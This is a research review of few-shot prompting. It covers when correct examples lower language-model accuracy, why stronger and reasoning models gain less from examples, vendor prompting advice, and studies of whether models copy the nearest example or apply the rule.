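| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 7.35 |
| 16 examples of template 1 | 3.75 |
| 400 examples of template 1 | 12.79 |
| Fine-tuning on template 1 | 58.73 |
| *Guessing among eight directions* | *12.5* |
| *Always answering the opposite side* | *60* |

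The drop to 3.75 percent is too large to be explained by the negative transfer that Andreakis and colleagues describe. They say the model learned the shortcut from the lake examples and applied it to templates that invert it. But only templates 5 and 6 invert it, so a model that had learned the shortcut would have scored 60 percent.

Without examples, about 72 percent of the model's wrong answers on the full benchmark repeated a direction from the question, usually the first one. In templates 1 to 4, the correct answer never appears in the question, so repeating a direction always fails. In templates 5 and 6, the correct answer is the second direction, so repeating the first one also fails. A model that usually repeats the first direction can therefore score lower than it would by guessing.

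The drop itself is also uncertain. Without examples, the model scored 4.38 percent on the whole benchmark (252 of 5,760 correct) but 7.35 percent on templates 2 to 6 (353 of 4,800). A part of the benchmark can't contain more correct answers than the whole, so the two measurements must have differed in some way. By the first measurement, the model scored at most 5.25 percent on templates 2 to 6, and the examples lowered its score by no more than 1.5 points.

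Another of the study's tests used examples from all six templates and left out only questions that began with "She is". On the "She is" questions, sixteen examples lowered accuracy from 7.40 to 2.60 percent, a larger drop than with lakes alone. The prompt in this test could include islands as well as lakes, so a lack of islands isn't needed to explain the first drop. With 400 lake examples, the model answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions. Always answering "south" would score 12.5 percent.

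The fine-tuning result is good evidence that a model can learn a wrong rule from correct but one-sided examples. The prompting result mostly shows that this small model could not learn either rule from a prompt.

Large models do much better on these questions without any examples. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models, and OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 92 percent. Andreakis and colleagues reused these scores and did not test newer large models. In *QSTRBench* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on a related test of 99 questions about the directions between points. Today's best models probably have little room to improve on the lake and island questions, though the two tests are not the same.

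### Film reviews that say "can't"

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses from correct examples in a prompt. The main task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They altered the example sentences to reverse the sentiment and changed the labels to match. For example, a sentence that calls a film wonderful, correctly labelled "positive", might become "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled "negative".

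Each prompt had 32 examples, and an instruction to judge sentiment accompanied every example and the test sentence. The test sentences were ordinary, unaltered ones. As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced the example sentences with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. These are the results when they replaced all 32, averaged over 100 runs:

| Model | No examples (%) | Ordinary examples (%) | Altered examples (%) | Neutral facts (%) |
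|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

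Llama-2-7B scored about 40 points lower than it did with no examples. Neutral facts have no correct sentiment label, yet for most models, using them as examples did less harm than using the altered examples. The altered examples must therefore have done more than take up space or obscure the task.

The examples probably lower accuracy because, as with the lakes, they fit two rules. A model can read the whole sentence, or it can look for a word like "wonderful" and answer the opposite. Both rules work on sentences with "can't", but the second fails on ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model comes to treat reversal as part of the task. Llama-2-7B did not follow the second rule consistently. Its score was near the 50 percent expected from guessing, and following that rule every time would have put it near zero.

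If a model ignores "can't", the altered examples work like the reversed labels that Wei and colleagues used. In that experiment, it was the larger models that followed the reversed labels. Here, accuracy hardly changed for the largest models in the newer families, perhaps because they used the word that explained the labels. Small models lost the most accuracy, as they did in the grid of reasoning tests, although Llama-2-70B lost more than Llama-2-13B.

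A few ordinary examples limited the loss of accuracy even in the weakest model, Llama-2-7B, which scored 95.0 percent when half the examples were altered and 80.3 percent when three quarters were. Their position also mattered. With only four ordinary examples left, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9 percent when they were at random positions and 58.1 percent when they were all at the start of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern, scoring 88.5 percent with random positions and 92.8 percent with the four at the start, so the last examples don't always count most.

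### Correct is not the same as useful

Qiu and colleagues distinguish an example's correctness from its usefulness, which they call utility. An example is correct if its answer is right for its own question, regardless of the rest of the prompt. Its usefulness is the gain from adding it to the prompt while keeping the other examples in place. That gain can change with the model, the other examples and the test questions.

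To show the effect of the test questions, Qiu and colleagues altered those as well. The next table gives scores on altered test sentences:

| Model | No examples (%) | Ordinary examples (%) | Altered examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
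| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

On altered sentences, ordinary examples lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 42 points, although the model had scored 100 percent on ordinary sentences whichever examples it was given. A test with only ordinary sentences would not have shown that examples could lower its accuracy. For most models, altered examples worked better than ordinary ones on altered sentences. The two smallest models in the table were exceptions and did worst when the examples matched the test. Matching examples to the test questions is sensible, but it doesn't help a model that can't handle the negation.

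The idea of usefulness also helps explain why position matters. Suppose a model gives each example a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The altered examples then have a combined weight *m*, which need not equal their share of the prompt. If 28 of 32 examples are altered and all have equal weight, *m* is 87.5 percent. If the four ordinary ones count half as much as the others, it is 28/30, or 93.3 percent. Removing one altered example of weight *w* reduces *m* to

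(*m* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

If errors on ordinary sentences rise with *m*, removing that example lowers the error rate, so its usefulness is negative. This explanation is simplified and has not been confirmed by measurement. Qiu and colleagues replaced examples in groups and did not measure the usefulness of each one.

### Distracting details

In two further experiments, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant information to the examples' questions but left the answers and written working unchanged. For logic problems, they added facts about other people and shuffled the statements. For maths problems, they added numbers, such as the weight of the marbles in a question about how many there are.

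These distracting examples were usually less useful than clean ones, but still better than none. On the hardest logic problems, Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.5 percent without examples, 74.5 with eight clean ones and 67.6 with eight distracting ones. Nine of the twelve models did at least slightly better with distracting examples than with none. Of the other three, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B had already lost a point or two with clean examples. Only Llama-3.1-8B was helped by clean examples and hurt by distracting ones, scoring 53.0 percent without examples, 57.8 with clean ones and 51.9 with distracting ones.

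The maths test used only the Llama-2 models. On the harder problems, distracting details in all sixteen examples lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 50.5 to 28.2 percent, while the two larger models gained slightly. On the easier problems, the 7B model lost 9 points, the 70B model lost 6, and the 13B model gained 1.5. The results for film reviews, logic and maths all suggest that small models are at more risk of losing accuracy, but none shows a size above which models are safe.

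### Examples of the parts before a question about the whole

Some questions need two skills together, and it seems natural to show the model an example of each. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that more of these examples can make things worse. They used symbols to stand for simple tasks. In one case, a star means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash means "swap the two words". A prompt in this style looks like this:

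```
* hot up -> cold down
tree lamp # -> lamp tree
* early big # -> small late
* rich tall # ->
```

The first two lines each show one skill, and the third shows both. The correct answer to the last line is "short poor".

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested twelve open models on nine combined tasks of this kind. More examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. When the number of examples for each simple task rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5 percent. The models often carried out only one of the two tasks, which here would give "poor short". When the prompt contained more examples of opposites, the model more often gave opposites without swapping them.

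The symbols seem to cause much of the confusion. When the researchers changed the symbols in the combined examples and the test question to unrelated ones, adding simple examples made little difference. Conversely, examples of the combined task lowered accuracy on questions about a simple task.

These tests compared a few simple examples with many, and always included at least two for each skill, so they don't show that a couple of simple examples are worse than none. When a prompt has 30 examples for each of the two skills and only two for the combination, 60 examples show something other than the test task, and a model that follows the majority will answer incorrectly.

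Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not reliably solve the problem. A model might get as far as "poor short" and then apply both operations again instead of just swapping. Labelling the steps worked better. In this method, every example has three numbered slots, and an example of a single skill fills only the slots it belongs to, with question marks in the third. These are some of the scores with 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination:

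| Model | Plain examples (%) | Intermediate result shown (%) | Steps labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

Labelled steps beat plain examples in all twelve models except Llama-2-7B. So most models could use the content of the plain examples once the prompt made clear where it belonged. For Llama-3.3-70B, one of the newer models in the test, showing the intermediate result was enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not test the most powerful models of the time, such as GPT-5.

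### Easy examples before harder problems

A user who writes one example by hand will often choose an easy problem. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *RULEARENA*, tested this with real rules for airline baggage fees, income tax and player transactions in the NBA, the American basketball league. They put the rules themselves in every prompt, asked for written reasoning, and compared no example with one solved problem from the easiest of three levels. The NBA task was to decide whether a set of signings and trades was legal, and if not, which team had broken the rules in which transaction. Accuracy on it changed as follows:

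| Model | Level 1, without → with example (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 40 → 49 | 36 → 25 | 22 → 26 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 44 → 53 | 43 → 35 | 30 → 17 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 49 → 56 | 30 → 29 | 28 → 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 → 58 | 40 → 47 | 28 → 26 |
| GPT-4o | 40 → 40 | 26 → 28 | 24 → 20 |
| o1-preview | 44 → 58 | 47 → 40 | 24 → 20 |
| *Average* | *43 → 52* | *37 → 34* | *26 → 20* |

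The easy example helped with easy problems and mostly hurt with hard ones. Some of the losses are tiny. Level 3 has only 46 problems, so Claude's drop from 28 to 26 percent is a single problem. Llama-3.1 405B lost about eight problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

On baggage fees, an easy example instead raised o1-preview's accuracy by 9 points on level 1, 18 on level 2 and 25 on level 3 (from 21 to 46 percent). The results may differ because baggage and NBA problems get harder in different ways. A harder baggage problem has more bags, and the model can repeat the same calculation for each one. A harder NBA problem has more teams, players and transactions, which can bring in rules that the easy example never used.

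Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in two NBA rules that appeared in the example, one on contracts for players over 38 and the other on how much of a team's salary limit its free agents take up. Without the example, the models never applied either rule. With the example, they applied the salary rule in 23 percent of the problems that needed it, but only 20 percent of their uses of the rule were in such problems. The example led the models to use the rule but didn't show them when it applied.

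That could account for some of the wrong verdicts, but Zhou and colleagues could not confirm it because their NBA answers don't include the intermediate steps. Across all the rules, the example usually made the models better at finding the relevant ones, even at the levels where accuracy fell. Another possibility is that a single example biases the model towards the one verdict it shows, legal or illegal. Running the hard problems again with a hard example, and with one example of each verdict, would help separate these explanations.

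## Why stronger models gain less from examples, and where they still gain

GPT-3-davinci-003 needed many examples to solve most of the bat-and-ball problems, while GPT-4 solved nearly all the Cognitive Reflection Test problems with none. A stronger model may get less from an example because it makes few mistakes to begin with, because the instruction alone tells it what to do, or because it works out the procedure by reasoning before it answers. Each explanation predicts a different way to bring the gain back:

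| Why the example adds little | What should restore the gain |
|---|---|
| The model has little headroom | Harder problems |
| The instruction already identifies the task and the format | A vaguer instruction |
| The model's own reasoning does the example's work | Making the model answer at once |

### Worked solutions for GSM8K and MATH

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples still help with maths, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

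Examples at first seemed to help on GSM8K because of a scoring error. The standard scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, even when the model had boxed a different number. Models that copied the examples' ending, "So the answer is", got credit for their answers. When the researchers used the boxed number instead, prompts without examples scored highest. That comparison corrected only the scores for prompts without examples, but later comparisons corrected all the scores.

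With corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues tested seven methods of choosing eight examples. Most did no better than giving no examples. On GSM8K, a few methods raised scores by about 0.2 points, or three questions. On MATH, nearly all the methods lowered the scores of the two Qwen2.5 models the researchers tested most closely. MATH is the harder set, so a lack of room to improve can't be the only reason the examples didn't help.

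To test whether the examples were too simple for these models, Cheng and colleagues replaced the solutions with ones from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new examples usually worked better than the old ones, and with six of them, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH than it did with no examples. In most cases, though, the new examples still gave little or no advantage over using no examples.

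The researchers also damaged the examples by replacing half the text with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy barely changed in most tests, especially for the 72B model. They concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. The examples corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91, so they affected what the model wrote, though perhaps no more usefully than any other change to the prompt.

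Examples clearly helped Llama-3.2-1B and two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, even with corrected scoring. They did not help Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is much smaller than both older models, so size alone doesn't determine whether examples help. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that they no longer need one in the prompt. That is plausible, but every model also received instructions to reason and to present its answer in a particular way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of clear instructions.

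### One example on easy and hard maths

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect of a single example on three sets of maths problems. MAWPS is the easiest and MATH the hardest. These are the scores without an example and with one chosen at random:

| Model | MAWPS (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 83.5 → 81.6 | 41.4 → 40.5 | 9.6 → 9.0 |
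| Llama-3-8B | 95.1 → 95.1 | 82.0 → 81.3 | 32.4 → 33.0 |
| ChatGPT | 90.6 → 85.8 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 48.2 → 50.3 |
| GPT-4 | 94.1 → 97.6 | 95.4 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 70.2 |

The researchers also tried other ways of choosing the example, such as similarity to the test question. For Llama-3-8B, all eleven methods raised accuracy on MATH, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but only two did so on each of the easier sets. Liu and colleagues think the model could already solve the easier problems and the example sometimes misled it. The MATH gains are small, though, and the score without an example was uncertain by about 2 points.

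GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Every method raised its accuracy on MAWPS, where it had only 5.9 points of headroom, and lowered its accuracy on MATH, where it had 24.2. Headroom therefore doesn't guarantee that an example will help. ChatGPT did better on MATH with every method, although the paper's introduction mentions it as a case where accuracy fell.

Liu and colleagues also derived a condition under which one example is sure to reduce a model's error on a test question. In simplified notation, it is

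r g > s (u + c)

Here *g* measures how much a small change in the model could still reduce its error on the question, *s* is the distance between the example and the question in the model's internal representation, and *u* measures how unsettled the model is about the example's solution. The other terms, *r* and *c*, do not depend on the example. When a model already answers a question well, *g* is small, so only an example very close to the question can meet the condition.

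The proof uses a simplified transformer, and an example that fails the condition may still help. But the condition led to a useful method, which favours examples with low *s* and *u* and gives no example if none is close enough. It was the only method that beat the no-example prompt on all three sets for both Llama models. On MATH, it reduced GPT-4's loss to 0.6 points.

### When reasoning replaces the example

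A more direct test is to give the same examples to models that answer immediately and to models that reason first. Thieffry and Martinc (*Assessing Readability with LLMs*, 2026) ran this test with five open models that judged how difficult texts were to read. The texts came from three English collections and one Slovenian collection, each with 3 to 13 difficulty levels. "One-shot" here means one example per level, so a one-shot prompt contained at least three examples.

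The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts the texts in the same order of difficulty as the human labels and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The first example per level added:

| How the model answered | Gain in rank correlation |
|---|---|
| At once | +0.080 |
| After an analysis that the prompt asked for | +0.063 |
| After reasoning it was trained to do | +0.016 |
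| In a second call, after an analysis in the first | +0.015 |

This is what you would expect if reasoning partly replaces the example. But the fivefold difference in gain, +0.080 without reasoning and +0.016 with it, appears only in rank correlation. On measures of whether the model chose the right level, the gain was about 1.3 times as large without reasoning as with it. Thieffry and Martinc conclude that reasoning replaces examples mainly in ordering the texts, not in placing them on the scale.

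On a collection of texts with three levels, Gemma 3 27B, answering immediately, had a rank correlation of 0.147 without examples and 0.572 with one per level. Without examples, its F1 score, which measures exact agreement, was 0.168, almost the same as the 0.167 it would get by giving every text the same level. The prompt already defined the levels, but the model apparently needed an example of each to use them all. This increase in correlation would account for about a third of the average gain of 0.080.

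The averages are also less certain than they look. The researchers ran their best reasoning model twice on the same 567 texts, with one example per level each time but different hardware and settings, and the two rank correlations differed by 0.122. Averaging over models and collections reduces this noise, but a difference of a few hundredths could still be partly due to chance.

The evidence from text classification is mixed. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that four examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on sorting news by topic by 7.8 points when it answered immediately, but by only 1.1 when it reasoned first. On sarcasm detection, the gains were 10.3 and 10.1 points, so reasoning replaced almost none of the benefit of examples. Perhaps a model can work out an article's topic by reasoning, but not which statements a particular group of people considered sarcastic.

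### What developers advise

DeepSeek made the strongest public statement against examples when it released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, saying that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades performance" (quoted by tnn1t1s in *Few-Shot Prompting*). A possible reason is that R1 already has its own procedure for working through problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model was trained on thousands of samples of conversational thinking and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

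The advice against examples doesn't apply to every reasoning model or every number of examples. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that reasoning models consistently did better with one worked example than with several. Prompts that guided the reasoning also cut excessive rechecking by about 90 percent in some cases, so an example may help a reasoning model by showing it when to stop.

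OpenAI's advice is more cautious than DeepSeek's. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users of its o-series reasoning models to start without examples and add them as needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome and leave the method to the model.

Anthropic once advised users to include three to five examples and said that more would improve performance. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends a few examples for accuracy and consistency, but mainly presents them as a way to control format, tone and structure. It also recommends varying the examples so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

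Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) warns that examples of how to use a software tool narrow the range of approaches the company's newest models try. It recommends designing the tool so that its use is clear without examples. A to-do list that accepts only the statuses "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" already shows the model what to enter, so an example would add little.

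### A map that exists only in the prompt

Training can't supply facts that someone has just made up. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, built puzzles in which each fruit has a place on an invented map. One of their puzzles fits this grid, which the model never sees:

```
prune      pear       apple       berry
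lime       tomato     cucumber    date
banana     grape      mango       avocado
pineapple  raspberry  strawberry  olive
```

The model gets a list of 48 to 80 fruits, produced by a random walk that moves to a neighbouring fruit at each step, such as "prune, lime, banana, grape, mango". It then gets six pairs, including "lime → cucumber" and "pear → berry", and has to complete "prune →" with only the instruction "Complete the pattern." The answer is "apple", because each pair moves two places to the right.

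Matsutani and colleagues call this prompt zero-shot, although it already contains six solved pairs. Each example they add is a complete puzzle with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits are in different places in every puzzle, so the model can't copy an answer from an example.

More examples raised accuracy in all nine models tested, six open and three commercial. In the Qwen3 models, examples still helped when they came from grids of a different shape. The commercial models ran with reasoning off or set low and a limit of 16 tokens per answer. With reasoning off and 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80 percent.

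A model can partly solve these puzzles without using the map. No fruit in the six pairs is the answer, and neither is "prune", which leaves only "apple", "raspberry" and "olive" out of the 16 fruits. A model that learns this from the examples and guesses among those three will be right a third of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if it guesses among all the fruits.

To check for elimination, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the test puzzle, which destroyed the information about which fruits are neighbours. The smaller Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so elimination probably explains most of their gain. The commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk. They also got better at choosing among the three remaining fruits with more examples, which elimination can't explain. The researchers conclude that elimination produced a large part, but not all,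 of the improvement.

The test puzzle already contains the walk and the pairs, so the examples add no facts about its map. They seem to show the model that it should use the walk to interpret the pairs. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed either the walks or the pairs from the examples, or gave the pairs random answers.

Measurements inside three Qwen3 models support this explanation. A simple program could read from the models' activations which fruits were neighbours, about equally well regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. The models had therefore formed some of the map without any examples. The damage from erasing this information, relative to erasing unrelated information, was greater when the prompt had 16 examples than when it had none. This difference was statistically significant in 12 of 15 combinations of model and grid. The examples apparently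 made the models rely more on a map they already had.

Matsutani and colleagues also found gains on other tasks, including ARC-AGI, where a model has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The added examples were puzzles with different rules. But the score was based on correct cells rather than fully solved puzzles, and copying the input grid would get 51 percent of cells right on the first version of the test and 57 percent on the second. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning what a solution usually looks like.

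The fruit puzzles show that a strong model can still gain a lot from examples when it has to answer at once and the instruction gives almost no information about the task. They don't show how much it would gain if it could reason first, or if it were told that the list is a walk across a grid and that every pair makes the same move.

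## Copying the nearest example or applying the rule

Some models solved part of the fruit puzzles by elimination, without using the map. A correct answer after an example is similarly ambiguous, because copying a piece of the example often gives the same answer as applying its rule. Suppose the ending "-um" in an invented language means one of something. A prompt shows "one fen = fen-um" and asks for "one wug". A model that applies the rule answers "wug-um", but so does a model that copies the last ending it saw. Only a question on which copying and the rule give different answers can distinguish the two models.

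### The missing combination

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test from such questions. A simplified prompt looks like this:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

The first four lines give an ending for each size and each number. The next three show how the endings combine, with size before number. No line shows "big" and "many" together, so the model has to work out that combination.

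| Strategy | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | "big" takes "-or" and "many" takes "-nak" | wug-or-nak |
| Copy the closest example | take "zud-or-um" and replace "zud" with "wug" | wug-or-um |

"Big one zud" counts as the closest example because it shares the size the question asks for. The real prompts contain 14 solved lines, two of each kind, in random order. Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't have learned in training that "many" takes "-nak".

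Let p_c be the probability that the model gives to the copied answer and p_r the probability that it gives to the rule-consistent one. The test's main measure is

P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 0.03 and "wug-or-nak" 0.01, P(copy) is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. The calculation ignores the other 96 percent of the probability, so P(copy) shows which of the two answers is more likely, but not how often the model would write either.

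### Seventeen models

Yang and colleagues tested 17 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. P(copy) was at least 0.70 in six of them, at most 0.30 in eight, and in between for three. Here are some from each group:

| Model | P(copy) | Correct answer ranked first of four (%) | Correct answer written (%) | Copied answer written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
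| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7 | 3 | 47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34 | 6 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69 | 30 | 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86 | 43 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100 | 93 | 0 |

The four ranked answers are the four possible pairs of endings, so guessing would score 25 percent. In the last two columns, the model had no options to choose from.

Model size alone doesn't determine whether a model favors the copied answer or the rule. Pythia-12B favors copying, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, favors the rule. Within the two Qwen families, though, larger models copied less. Five of the six models that favored copying belong to the older Pythia family, so the results for that group mostly reflect one family.

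"Copying" also overstates what these six models do. When they wrote their own answers, only 7 to 47 percent matched the copied one. They often gave a single ending and stopped.

The correct answer also uses a pair of endings that appears nowhere in the prompt, so a model might avoid it because it is unfamiliar, without copying any particular line. In a version of the test with real noun endings from Southern Quechua, models did not consistently prefer the closest example's endings to another pair from the prompt. In that version at least, models favoured pairs already in the prompt.

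### Which words control the answer

Yang and colleagues blocked a model's attention to chosen words to find out what its preference depended on. The words stayed in the prompt, but the model could not draw information directly from them when it answered.

With the full prompt, Pythia-2.8B favoured the copied answer by odds of about 8 to 1. Blocking the closest example's last ending ("-um" in the wug prompt) made it favour the correct answer by about 13 to 1. Qwen3-8B favoured the correct answer by about 7,000 to 1 with the full prompt. Blocking the word in the question that named the missing value ("many") made it favour the copied answer by between 4 and 5 to 1. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect on either model.

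The second result is also evidence against elimination. A model could find "wug-or-nak" by noticing which pair of endings the examples leave out, but it wouldn't need the word "many" to do that.

Pythia's change of preference doesn't mean it could write the correct answer. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues took prompts that asked for a combination already in the examples. They replaced the model's activations at the word for the second attribute with activations from a prompt that asked for the other value. When the resulting combination was also in the examples, the Pythia models wrote it in 59 to 69 percent of trials. When it was missing from the examples, they wrote it in at most 8 percent, while the models that preferred the rule wrote it in 26 to 91 percent. The Pythia models could evidently use the question to find a combination in the examples, but they could rarely build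 a new one.

### The order in which the abilities appear

The developers of OLMo-2-7B released versions saved during its training, which let Yang and colleagues date each ability:

| Ability | Training text so far (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| Starts the answer with the right word | 11 |
| Gives the right ending for the first attribute alone | 76 |
| Writes combinations that the examples show | 224 |
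| Gives the right ending for the second attribute alone | 338 |
| Depends more on the question than on the closest ending | 336–630 |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than guessing would | 1,464 |
| Writes the missing combination in 15 percent of answers | 3,586 |

The change in what the answer depends on came more than 800 billion tokens before the first sign of it in accuracy, so a researcher looking only at scores would have seen no progress in between.

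The Pythia models may copy because their training ended at about 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2-7B had not yet switched from copying to applying the rule at that point in its own training. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because OLMoE was trained on 5 trillion tokens and never made the switch.

The timing depends on the thresholds, which range from 15 percent for writing the missing combination to 85 percent for starting with the right word. The order also varies. When the test used arbitrary codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2-7B did better than chance on the missing combination after 143 billion tokens, long before it could reliably write the combinations it had seen. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, accuracy rose at the same time as the change or slightly before it.

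### Good answers near the examples

An earlier paper, *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), tested models on short lists of digits that changed according to a hidden rule. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. Given five examples, Claude 3.5 answered 79 percent of new items correctly but stated the rule correctly only 44 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues suspected that models work from whichever example is most like the question. An example showing that [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7] is a near neighbour of [3, 4, 7], because no position differs by more than 1. They varied how near the examples were, and GPT-4o scored as follows with five examples and lists of five elements:

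| Form of the problem | Random examples (%) | Near in every position (%) | Near in at least one position, not all (%) | Near in no position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 66 | 84 | 69 | 49 |
| Everyday stories | 36 | 52 | 35 | 23 |
| Python functions | 71 | 84 | 72 | 57 |
| Strings of letters | 46 | 63 | 50 | 36 |

Near examples helped in every form. GPT-4o can't have been copying whole answers, since [10, 10, 7] is wrong for [3, 4, 7]. It must have adjusted the near example's answer or used some rule. It still solved about half the number lists when no example was near, far better than guessing.

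Success near the examples often didn't extend to items farther away. In one setting, when GPT-4o solved a test item, it also solved over 90 percent of the items within a distance of 1. In another setting, it solved only about half the items across the whole range.

Li and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at reasoning from rules and good at reasoning from neighbouring examples. But a model that infers the wrong rule could show the same pattern. If every example list ends in 7, for instance, "add the last number to the second" and "add 7 to the second" fit the examples equally well and give the same answer for any new list that ends in 7. Examples that are close together fit more of these wrong rules. As this explanation predicts, GPT-4o succeeded on cases further from the neighbouring examples when the researchers spread those examples out.

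The wording of the examples also affected accuracy, which was highest when the examples and the question had the same form. Examples carried over better between number lists and Python functions than between either of these and stories. The underlying rule was identical, so even examples of the same task type helped less when their form differed from the question's.

*MatheMagic* (2025) found a similar weakness in arithmetic with altered rules. Most models given the rule in words, without examples, did better than a model given 512 examples and no rule. The examples still had an effect. On questions where ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B gave the ordinary answer 14.5 percent of the time after 64 examples of a consistent altered rule, and 44.5 percent of the time when the examples followed no consistent rule.

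GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are now old, and the wug test covered only small models, so we can't tell from these scores how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Training on definitions

If a model copies because it never learned to combine endings, suitable training might fix that. Yang and colleagues continued the training of SmolLM2-1.7B on a billion more tokens, with different kinds of text mixed in:

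| Added text | P(copy) afterwards | Missing combination written (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary text | about 0.84 | 1.3 |
| Real passages that define a term and use it later | about 0.84 | 1.3 |
| Synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations (3 percent of the text) | 0.006 | 99.4 |

Reading definitions made no difference, but practice in answering questions from them did. The researchers also suppressed the copying in a smaller model by penalising ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer, until those heads almost stopped attending to the closest ending. The model still never wrote the missing combination.

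The smaller model learned something more general than a list of answers, because it learned to write missing combinations even when none of the synthetic documents required one. In one variant, every combination required as an answer also appeared elsewhere in the same document, attached to a different word. The model still wrote missing combinations in 65 and 77 percent of answers in two runs, compared with 71 and 84 percent when the documents did require them.

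The smaller model also improved on the versions with codes and Quechua endings, but the benefit of training didn't extend far. When the researchers gave five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters similar training, all five wrote at least 91 percent of the missing combinations, but none improved consistently on other tasks that require combining parts. OLMo-2-7B's score fell by 17 to 22 points on SCAN, a test of turning commands into sequences of actions.

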